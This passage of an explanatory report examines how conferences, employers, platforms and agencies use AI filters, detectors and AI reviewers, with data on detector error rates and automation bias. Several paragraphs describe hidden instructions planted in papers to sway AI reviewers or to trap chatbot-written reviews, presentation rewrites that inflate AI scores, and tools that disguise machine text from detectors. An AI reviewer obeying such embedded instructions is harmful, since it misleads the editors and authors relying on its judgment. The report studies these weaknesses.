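In a voluntary survey of authors and committee members, 53.9% of those who answered about an AI review found it useful and 20.2% did not. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for spotting technical errors and 0.48 points higher for thoroughness. But they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and more nitpicking. The most common complaint in the written comments was that AI reviews were poor at judging how new or important a paper was, which is much of what a selective conference has to decide.

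It is harder to tell whether the AI reviews affected decisions. Of the committee members who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. If 13.8% of all papers had one member who changed their mind, that would still be more than 3,000 papers. But a changed opinion may not have changed the outcome, and because every paper received an AI review, there was no comparison group to show which decisions would have been different without one. NeurIPS, another big AI conference, set up a better test for 2026 by randomly assigning participating reviewers to work with or without a language model on each paper.

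AAAI is continuing the pilot for its 2027 conference, but it says reviewers will now see the AI review only after submitting their own. This is a sensible change because they can't copy the AI review or let it steer their first reading.

The flood of submissions clearly prompted the pilot, but it didn't force AAAI to delegate. The committee wrote as many reviews as it would have without the pilot, and also had to read an AI review of each paper, often a long one. OpenAI, a conference sponsor with a commercial interest in the pilot, donated the computing credits. AAAI could have afforded the reviews, which cost under $1 per paper and less than $23,000 in total, so the demonstration probably mattered more to OpenAI than the donation did to AAAI.

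### Reviewers who delegate without asking

While AAAI was testing AI reviews openly, many reviewers elsewhere were already submitting AI reviews as their own. In late 2025 the detector company Pangram analyzed ICLR's papers and reviews for a bounty that a researcher had offered on social media, and published all its results. It classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A similar test classed nearly all reviews from 2022 as human-written.

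The 21% figure depends heavily on the detector. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's method with a new one on reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's method classed 24% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, while the new one classed only 5% that way. Across the whole conference, those rates would mean about 18,000 and 3,800 reviews, respectively. The methods disagreed mostly about reviews that a person might have written and a model polished.

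Pangram's labels have some independent support. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases in which an ICLR author had accused a particular reviewer of generating a review with AI, and Pangram had flagged 50 of those reviews. But authors presumably complained about the most blatant reviews, including one whose writer admitted using ChatGPT, so the agreement is weak evidence that Pangram labels less obvious reviews correctly.

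ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Reviewers could have a model tidy up their English if they said so, but they broke the rules if they had it write the review and didn't disclose it. Pangram's figure cannot show how many reviewers disclosed their use of AI.

ICLR's organisers ran two AI detectors on every review because there were too many for people to check consistently. If both detectors classed a review as entirely machine-written, the area chair, the senior researcher responsible for the paper, got an email and decided whether the review was any good. Requiring both detectors to agree lowers the risk of a false accusation, and because the area chair judged quality, a sound review could survive even if a machine had helped to write it.

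ICLR handled invented references similarly. A program looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore checked each flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists, so the program saved search time without anyone having to trust its judgment.

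The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a firmer line for 2026. According to its *Intro LLM Policy*, the organisers agreed at the start that their top priority was to keep language models from evaluating papers. They then gave reviewers a choice between a strict policy, which banned all AI use, and a permissive one, which let them use AI to understand a paper and polish a review. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the strict one.

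Some reviewers who had accepted the strict policy used AI anyway. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the organisers caught them. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. Human readers would not see the instruction, but a reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases. The odds of anyone choosing that pair by chance were below one in ten billion.

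The trap caught 795 ICML reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people. A person checked every one. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers involved. The true number of violations must be higher, because people learned about the trap early in the reviewing period and anyone who rewrote the chatbot's answer could have avoided detection.

The flood of submissions probably contributed to reviewers' use of AI, since reviewing is unpaid and conferences keep asking for more of it. But ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each, which is a lot for a busy researcher but still manageable. Convenience seems at least as good an explanation, especially for the ICML reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. This kind of delegation is also harder for a gatekeeper to control than an official filter. A conference can insist that people make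 every decision and still end up relying on the opinion of a chatbot it neither chose nor tested.

### Rejected on a detector's score

NeurIPS 2026 went furthest of these conferences, in its small track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The organisers required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. They ran Pangram's detector on all 969 submissions. It splits a paper into passages, estimates how likely each is to contain machine-written text, and reports the percentage of passages it flags. NeurIPS (2026) acted on the scores as follows.

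| Share of passages flagged | What else counted against the paper | Result | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Nothing | Rejected, normally without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, or another rejected one | Rejected, normally without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors had denied using AI or not declared it | Rejected, normally without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | Nothing | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had followed the rule | 123 |

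The detector's output decided the outcome for the 77 papers in the first row, which is full delegation. People still chose the rule, the detector and the thresholds, and did so cautiously. The organisers set the detector to assess passages of about 100 words instead of its usual 250 to 350, so that a little machine text would not cause a long stretch of human writing to be flagged. This cut the share of papers scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also ran the detector at its usual settings on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, before ChatGPT existed, and all scored below 50%.

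Authors had to supply version histories for the 123 papers in the last row, showing what they had written before using AI and how they had checked its changes afterwards. This moves the work from the gatekeeper to the sender. The organisers argued that the research community should not have to bear the burden of drawing finer distinctions between responsible and irresponsible use of AI.

The NeurIPS organisers objected that readers of machine-written papers have to work out whether the authors meant, or had even checked, what the text said. They had tried asking authors to declare their use of AI, but that wasn't enough because too many submissions seemed to break the rule. The number of papers doesn't explain the decision, since ICLR found human reviewers for many times more, and NeurIPS could presumably have found enough for 969. Of the five settings, this is the best example of senders'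 behaviour pushing a gatekeeper to let a filter decide. Even here, the organisers decided that reading the papers wasn't worth the effort, not that it was impossible.

### Hiring

Employers are getting more applications, but the available numbers come mostly from the recruitment industry. According to a careers site's report that Narayanan lists as an industry source, LinkedIn received about 11,000 applications a minute in July 2025, and applications overall were up more than 45% from the previous year. The report also found that jobseekers who used AI completed 41% more applications, but they may have been keener to begin with, so that figure doesn't measure AI's effect.

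Much of what is publicly known about the screening comes from a lawsuit against Workday, which sells software used by more than 11,500 organisations. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. The case, Mobley v. Workday, is testing whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for discrimination when its customers do the hiring.

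Three features are in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with the job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants whom a recruiter might want to contact. Workday says that each employer decides whether to turn them on, and that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. That may be formally true, but the software can still heavily influence who is rejected, because a recruiter who doesn't read the whole list effectively rejects the applicants ranked near the bottom.

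The court has not yet decided whether Workday's hiring tools discriminate. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). By September the plaintiffs were also asking to sue on behalf of wider classes of applicants (BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to refuse that request and to break up the age group. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

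Workday's arguments, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how little an applicant can find out. To belong to the age group, a person must show that the AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. That may be because it never happened, but applicants normally see only a rejection or silence, so they would have no evidence even if it had.

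Workday also points out that applicants described being rejected or hearing nothing both at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most people who apply for any popular job are rejected or hear nothing, whoever does the sorting. A proper test would compare rejection rates for similar applicants at the two kinds of employer.

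Fewer than one in five of these employers had turned on a disputed feature, although all of them were hiring while applications were rising. Some of the others may have used another company's AI or plain keyword rules, but if the volume of applications alone forced employers to use AI screening, a larger share should have turned on features already available in their software.

The timing also suggests that AI-generated applications were not the original reason employers adopted screening tools. Mobley sued within months of ChatGPT's release, over rejections that came before it could have had much effect on hiring. Online forms had already made applying easy, and employers had long wanted to fill jobs faster and with fewer recruiters. Generative AI has given employers another reason to keep screening tools and rely on them more.

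### Platforms and payments

Social media companies were also removing posts automatically well before generative AI, because people uploaded far more than any staff could check and software could recognise copies of banned images without understanding them. Companies have also relied more on software for reasons unrelated to any attack. In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos before anyone had reviewed them. It removed about 11 million videos in the next quarter, roughly twice the usual number, and later that year returned some of the work to people.

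TikTok has more recently cut human moderation, putting several hundred British jobs at risk in August 2025. It said that automation already accounted for more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. Saving money is an obvious motive. The percentage is a poor guide to who does the judging, because easy cases such as spam and repeat uploads can make up most removals while people still handle the disputed ones. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record in a public database whether they used automation in each decision to restrict content, but totals drawn from it have the same problem.

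Banks have faced real adversaries for much longer. Card companies began using neural networks to score payments for fraud in the early 1990s. These filters can hold a payment within a fraction of a second, which no human reviewer could do, and the customer can often release it by confirming the purchase. They rely mainly on data such as the amount, the place and the customer's past spending, so better-written text doesn't help a thief get past them.

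Cloned voices and forged documents cause a different problem, because they imitate the evidence people use to check doubtful cases. A bank employee could once take some reassurance from a familiar voice on the phone, and an insurer could do the same with a photograph of a damaged car. If both are easy to fake, human review becomes less useful for the cases a filter passes to a person. A bank or insurer could respond by buying software that looks for forgeries, or by getting the evidence another way, such as calling the customer back on a known number or sending someone to inspect the car. Fraud is a strong reason for banks and insurers to use filters, but generative AI only adds to a pressure they have faced for decades.

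### Public comments

American agencies must invite public comment before they make most rules, and people flooded agencies with submissions long before chatbots made it easy. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on net neutrality in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, many submitted in the names of real people without their consent. Most of the fakes came from either a campaign funded by the broadband industry or a single college student on the other side of the debate, who used simple software.

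In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through the official website. They made up more than half of the comments received. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them.

Agencies can handle a flood of comments like the one in 2017 without letting a machine judge anything. Software groups identical or nearly identical comments, and staff read one from each group. This works because officials have to consider the arguments people make but are not supposed to count comments as votes, so extra copies of an argument give them nothing more to consider.

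Language models could undermine this method by wording every copy differently, just as they help spammers avoid matching text. An agency would then need less transparent software that groups comments by meaning. Its mistakes would be harder for officials to spot, because a comment with an unusual point might be placed in a large group of ordinary ones and never be read. Members of Congress have a simpler option, since an office that cares mainly about its own voters can check whether a letter comes from one of them.

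### Cheaper, faster and already installed

A gatekeeper might adopt AI because it is cheap, quick or promoted by a supplier, and each reason applies in some of these cases. AAAI paid less for an AI review than the price of a coffee. Card payments have to be approved or declined faster than a person could review them. Workday's customers can add AI screening by changing a setting in software they already use. OpenAI and Pangram got valuable publicity from the conferences.

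These motives are hard to separate from the growth in machine-generated material, because having more to judge strengthens each of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scientific publishing. They found strong evidence that AI has increased the production of papers and that conferences have begun to automate reviewing. But few studies follow the whole sequence, so the researchers treat links inferred from separate studies as questions for research. How authors and reviewers adapt after a conference introduces new controls is much less clear.

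The AI conferences AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS draw on many of the same researchers, and all of them have had to deal with AI-written material. They responded differently. AAAI added an AI judge without a vote, ICLR used detectors to alert people, ICML tried to keep AI out of the evaluation, and one track of NeurIPS let a detector reject papers. This variety suggests that the amount of AI-written material did not by itself determine the rules they chose.

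They may yet converge if the pressure keeps rising or rises too suddenly for anyone to plan. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting. A single month could be a fluke, but no patent office can train enough examiners in a few weeks to handle such an increase. The office can let the queue grow, examine each application less carefully, limit what comes in or hand some of the work to software. Naito favors limiting what comes in, arguing that a person accountable for the result would still have to check the software's work.

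## How often are AI filters wrong, and can senders fool them?

How much checking a filter needs depends on how often it is wrong, which depends on both the filter and the base rate, the share of incoming material that is bad. Suppose a gatekeeper receives 10,000 submissions, and its filter catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the good ones.

| Share of submissions that are bad | Bad ones blocked | Good ones blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
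|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 20% | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |
| 2% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 0.2% | 19 | 100 | 16% |

The filter has the same error rates in every row. But when bad submissions are rare, it can block more good submissions than bad ones, even if it blocks only 1% of the good and 95% of the bad. A filter therefore looks most accurate during a flood of spam. If it then discourages spammers, bad submissions become rarer and a larger share of its blocks are mistakes, even though the filter hasn't changed.

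The gatekeeper can raise the threshold. Suppose that in the 2% case a higher threshold blocks only 0.1% of good submissions and catches 80% of bad ones. Then 94% of blocked submissions are bad, and only about 10 honest senders are wrongly blocked. But 40 bad submissions get through, up from 10.

### Detectors on untouched text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, measured this trade-off in Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older free detector. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, ranging from Amazon reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000, and had four language models write matching ones.

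Raising Originality.ai's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut its false positives from 0.27% to 0.11%, but increased the share of Claude Opus 4's passages it missed from 30% to 42%. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.7% of human passages at every threshold, probably because it gave almost every passage a score near 0 or 1. Pangram flagged no human passages at thresholds of 0.5 and above, and missed 1% to 4% of the machine-written ones. The free detector flagged 90% of human passages even at a threshold of 0.9. The choice of detector would have mattered more to a gatekeeper than the threshold.

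Very short texts were harder to classify. On passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero missed a fifth of the reviews that Google's Gemini had written.

Three later tests give similar results for text that nobody has edited or disguised. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions on passages of about 500 words by 99 authors. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) used peer reviews from 2017 and earlier. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, including three years of essays from before ChatGPT. The table's figures for Jabarian and Imas use a threshold of 0.5.

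| Test | Human text flagged by Pangram | Human text flagged by GPTZero | Machine text missed by Pangram | Machine text missed by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 0.7% | 1–3% | 0.3–3% |
| Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Saha and colleagues | 0% | 1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Isley and colleagues | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants | unknown | unknown |

The zeros should be read with some caution. A detector that wrongly flagged one passage in 1,000 would still make no errors on 1,992 passages about one time in seven. Saha and colleagues also warn that the companies may have trained their detectors on these reviews, which are old and public. The admissions essays are better evidence because they were private. Each applicant submitted at least five, so the error rate per essay was lower than the rate per applicant.

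Even good detectors disagree about individual texts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as machine-written. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 as human-written. An author could therefore be accused or cleared depending on which detector an editor used. The author also can't easily contest the result. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a detector gives only a label and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage.

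### Edited text and new models

Detectors do much worse on text that people write with help from AI. Saha and colleagues had language models polish human-written reviews without changing their content, a use that many conferences allow. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-written, and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The researchers calculate that a 3% error rate would produce 2,250 false accusations at a conference with 75,000 reviews. That assumes every reviewer followed the rules and used a model to polish their text. If only a fifth of reviewers used a model this way, there would be about 450 false accusations, which is still far too many to justify punishing people based on the score alone.

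These results don't necessarily undermine the NeurIPS rejections, which depended on Pangram flagging at least half of a paper's passages. Saha and colleagues think polishing alone would rarely produce that many false positives if errors in different passages were independent. But one author's style might trigger the detector repeatedly, and Saha and colleagues can't measure how often that happens from their short reviews.

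Detectors flag more human-written text when a model has edited it more heavily. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. The researchers treat this editing as help that institutions often permit, although they didn't limit the model to correcting grammar.

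Karr and colleagues then ran the machine-written abstracts through a commercial program that disguises AI text, and each detector flagged about 4% or fewer. Someone who openly uses AI to improve a draft could therefore be more likely to be flagged than someone who has AI write it and then disguises the text. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the disguised abstracts still made scientific sense. Other disguises worked less well. Pangram still marked 93% of Saha and colleagues' disguised reviews as wholly or partly machine-written. The program that Jabarian and Imas tried barely affected Pangram but made GPTZero miss about half the text.

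Detectors can also fail because a company releases a new model, even when no one is trying to evade them. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models released between June 2023 and August 2026 rewrite 4,000 old abstracts. They trained their own detectors and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on Meta's earlier models caught 99% of the abstracts rewritten by Llama 4. After they added Llama 4 to the training data, the detector caught 3.8% of the abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a newer Meta model.

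Most new models caused no such collapse. For 18 of the 20 models with a predecessor from the same company, detectors trained only on the predecessors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites. The two exceptions were the models whose vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models. A gatekeeper could measure that difference as soon as a model comes out to see whether its detector needs retesting.

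Training on every model helped but did not eliminate errors. The researchers ran 23 detectors together, one for each model. These caught nearly all the AI-written abstracts but wrongly flagged 12% of the human-written ones. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human-written abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts.

Pangram followed the same pattern as the single detector. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts and missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, but 80% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram retired that version in September 2026, and its replacement may do better. Gatekeepers that use detectors have to keep them up to date, as Hotmail did with its spam filter. Hotmail had the advantage that it could ask its users, who knew whether a message was spam.

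### Non-native writers

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors labelled more than half of the essays as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). This was probably because many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people with a limited vocabulary write predictably. When the researchers simplified the words in the American essays, detectors flagged more of them.

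The best current detectors seem to be largely free of this bias against non-native English writers. Among applicants to a competitive master's programme, Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had to take an English test. These applicants probably write better English than most learners, so the result may not hold for beginners. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words.

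*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Corrections by a human editor cut one detector's rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 20% to 27%. The study had no native writers for comparison, so it can't directly measure bias against non-native speakers, but it shows that many detectors react to style even when authorship stays the same.

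The direction of any bias may also depend on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers, the reverse of the English pattern. A university or magazine that uses a free detector because it can't afford a commercial one could still repeat the mistakes of 2023, and probably wouldn't notice unless it tested the detector on its own writers.

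### How well AI judges agree with experts

Isley and colleagues had a language model score the admissions essays on seven qualities, such as grammar, clarity and evidence of leadership. They weighted the scores to match admissions officers' ratings as closely as possible. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average rating. That is fairly close agreement, but many applicants would still get a different result than they would from the officers.

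In science, AI judges are better at producing criticisms than at recognising which matter. Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from Nature journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, while the top-rated human review scored 48%. But the model's individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews were much more alike than human ones.

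Dycke and Gurevych got a more worrying result in a 2026 experiment, also covered by Wang and colleagues. They altered 133 accepted papers, sometimes breaking the link between the evidence and a key conclusion and sometimes making changes that did not affect the science. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of change. A reviewer that can't tell a broken argument from a sound one shouldn't decide what a journal publishes, even if its comments are useful.

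Some of the evidence is ageing quickly. In a 2025 test with 91 known errors from published papers, no model found more than 21% of the errors, and at most 6% of the problems a model flagged were real. Newer models may do much better, but a gatekeeper would still need to test the model it uses on the kind of work it receives.

AI judges also tend to be lenient, as Verma's experiment with conference papers showed. Another study in the survey estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 were written with AI help. Papers with such a review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The researchers inferred AI use from the text, so they can't be sure it caused the difference.

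Because AI reviews are similar, they can share the same errors, which average accuracy doesn't measure. Three human reviewers may each overlook something different, so one can catch what another missed. Copies of the same model are more likely to overlook the same flaw, and other journals that use that model are likely to miss it too.

### Misleading an AI judge

Some authors have already tried to influence AI reviewers. Wang and colleagues report that an audit in July 2025 found 18 arXiv preprints with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable. In experiments, such instructions led AI reviewers to give higher scores and report fewer weaknesses. Some models were highly vulnerable and others much less so.

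Conferences can treat hidden instructions as misconduct and reject the paper, but an author who only changes the presentation is harder to deal with. In one 2026 experiment, researchers kept each paper's methods, data and results the same and changed how it described them. This raised the AI reviewer's score 75% of the time, and the average gain was 1.21 points out of ten. A second team got an average gain of 0.45 points.

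Clearer writing can improve a paper, so a higher score doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But in the first experiment, some criticisms became milder or disappeared even though the weaknesses remained. If rejected authors can raise their scores this way, rewriting takes them much less work than running another experiment.

Having an editor make the final decision may not solve the problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that inflated AI reviews could move editors' recommendations from rejection towards acceptance. There is little evidence so far that manipulation has changed real decisions at conferences or journals, partly because few of them have given AI reviews much weight.

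A gatekeeper should distrust accuracy figures measured on papers whose authors didn't know an AI would judge them, because authors who know can adapt. Keeping the model secret makes that harder but doesn't fully prevent it, since changes that raise a paper's score with one model often raise it with others.

Gatekeepers can also ask for evidence that is harder to polish. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which research auditors got 55% of cases right from the paper alone and 82% when they also had the code and experimental records.

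### The errors nobody sees

All these tests used material whose origin or quality the researchers already knew. An institution using a filter doesn't know this in advance. Readers eventually notice the bad submissions that get through, but nobody reads the good ones that the filter blocks, so those mistakes go undiscovered.

In the earlier case, where 2% of submissions are bad, the filter blocks 288 submissions, of which 98 are good. If five of those 98 senders complain and win, the gatekeeper will have recorded five mistakes in 288 blocks, or 1.7%, when the true figure is 34%. A manager who saw those records might reasonably lower the threshold and block even more.

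Retraining can make this worse. If the gatekeeper trains the next filter on its past decisions, the other 93 good submissions count as bad examples. The new filter learns to block similar material, and it looks accurate because it agrees with the old decisions.

A simple remedy is for the gatekeeper to have people read a random sample of the blocked submissions. If staff read 100 of the 288, they should find about 34 good ones, which makes the problem obvious. When 20% of submissions are bad, the filter blocks 1,980, and a random 200, about a tenth of them, should include about eight good ones. Allowing for chance, that puts the share of wrong blocks between about 2% and 8%, or roughly 40 to 150 honest senders.

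The sample has to be random. A sample of appeals would cover only senders who complain, and a sample of borderline scores would leave out errors the filter made with high confidence. Staff should also read some submissions that the filter passed, to find bad material it missed. They shouldn't be told which submissions it blocked, because knowing may lead them to look for faults in those.

Reading a submission is sometimes not enough to tell whether the filter was right. An employer may have to interview or even hire some rejected applicants to learn whether they were any good. Ordinary readers can't reliably tell whether a machine wrote something, so having them check a random sample works better for an AI judge than for a detector. A gatekeeper can measure a detector's false positives on submissions from before ChatGPT, as NeurIPS did, but it has no equivalent collection for measuring misses.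 Isley and colleagues could not estimate how many AI-written essays their detectors had missed.

Jabarian and Imas want regular public audits of detectors, similar to regulators' stress tests of banks. Nakajima and Mizuno would retest detectors whenever a new model comes out. Both proposals concern detectors in general, so a gatekeeper would still need its own random samples to learn how the filter treats its senders.

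### When honest senders use AI

Even a perfect AI detector wouldn't measure whether a submission is bad. In the admissions data, 56% of applicants in 2025 submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly machine-written, although the programme banned such essays. Essays had improved since ChatGPT came out, mainly in grammar, style and clarity, and international applicants' essays had improved most.

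Each AI-written essay still lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about 1.5 percentage points compared with similar applicants, or by 2.6 points after allowing for essay quality. The programme did not use a detector, but its admissions officers could often recognise AI writing. In a separate experiment, they rated essays lower when they thought a machine had written them, even after the researchers allowed for quality. Human readers, too, seem to treat machine writing as a fault in itself, though a hidden difference between applicants could explain part of the gap in admissions.

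That may be fair where the rules forbid AI or where the gatekeeper wants to know how well someone writes unaided. If the gatekeeper only wants to keep out bad material, a detector becomes less useful as more honest people use AI. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 10,000 submissions are bad. Suppose a machine wrote all the bad ones, and 30% of the 8,000 honest senders now have AI write for them. A detector that catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text will block 1,900 bad submissions and 2,336 good ones. Only 45% of the blocked submissions are bad, compared with 96% when no honest sender used AI, even though the detector identifies machine text as accurately as before.

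Jabarian and Imas suggest that universities could protect students who use AI lightly by setting a very strict limit on false positives. Saha and colleagues' tests support this for simple grammar corrections, which didn't noticeably raise the error rate. But the limit protects only text that detectors still classify as human. Pangram flagged none of Karr and colleagues' older abstracts in their original form, but it flagged most of them after a model had improved the prose. Raising the threshold slightly would not have helped much, because Pangram flagged almost the same share of the improved newer abstracts at a threshold of 0.6 as at 0.5.

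## Does a human reviewer behind the filter still decide?

Many gatekeepers guard against a filter's mistakes by having a person review whatever it flags. How much that person decides depends partly on how long they have for each item. Suppose a filter flags 10% of 500 items a day and staff spend six minutes on each of the 50, or five hours in total. If volume grows tenfold and staff hours stay the same, they have 36 seconds for each of 500 flagged items. A person still approves every decision, but barely has time to read the filter's score and agree with it. This is nominal review, meaning human approval given without enough time or information to change the outcome.

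The problem may not show up in the gatekeeper's records. Suppose the filter is wrong about one flagged item in ten, and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes when they have six minutes per item but only 20% when they have 36 seconds (invented rates). As flagged items grow from 50 to 500 a day, the mistakes reviewers correct rise from four to ten a day, and the mistakes they miss rise from one to 40. A manager who counts only corrections would think review had become more useful.

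Naito cites some evidence from research on patent examiners. Those whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Examiners may have granted more because a refusal needs written reasons, so granting is quicker.

A gatekeeper with too little time could instead review 50 of the 500 flagged items for six minutes each and openly let the filter decide the other 450. This would formally delegate more decisions to the filter, but 50 senders would get a proper review.

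### How often people follow wrong advice

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, even when other evidence contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this tendency, called automation bias, seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one of the largest effects, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion attached, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These drops probably overstate the harm compared with reading alone, because the higher figures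 come from readers who had correct advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a smaller effect among pathology experts, who judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. They gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to match the AI's 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 right answers. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned a right answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. They abandoned a right answer in about 7% of all assessments, but this rate isn't comparable with the radiologists' because it isn't limited to cases where the AI was wrong.

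Training may help reviewers reject incorrect AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. But the cadets were not similarly better at accepting correct advice.

Some researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did work like their own, the bias was much weaker or absent. That is encouraging for courts and journals, but less so for moderation contractors whose staff, much like the online workers, have to get through a queue quickly.

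Paying people for accuracy may not solve this. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the right one for each figure they rejected. An agency is likely to have the same problem if its staff can approve a filter's decision with one click but must write a justification to reverse it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

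A good filter is also hard to review because its mistakes are rare. Three in ten of the radiologists' suggestions were wrong, far more than a gatekeeper would normally tolerate. Naito cites research showing that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them. If a filter is right 99% of the time, so is a reviewer who always agrees with it, and a gatekeeper can't tell from the reviewer's accuracy whether they are reading anything. The gatekeeper could find out by planting a few known mistakes among the flagged items.

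Giving reviewers explanations doesn't reliably help either. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer parole decisions in an experiment. But according to Naito, explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias, and Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people do worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. Asking reviewers to record their own view first, as AAAI plans to do in 2027, gives them something to compare with the AI's answer, but the pathologists who recorded theirs first still lost more right answers than they gained.

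### Can oversight make a bad filter acceptable?

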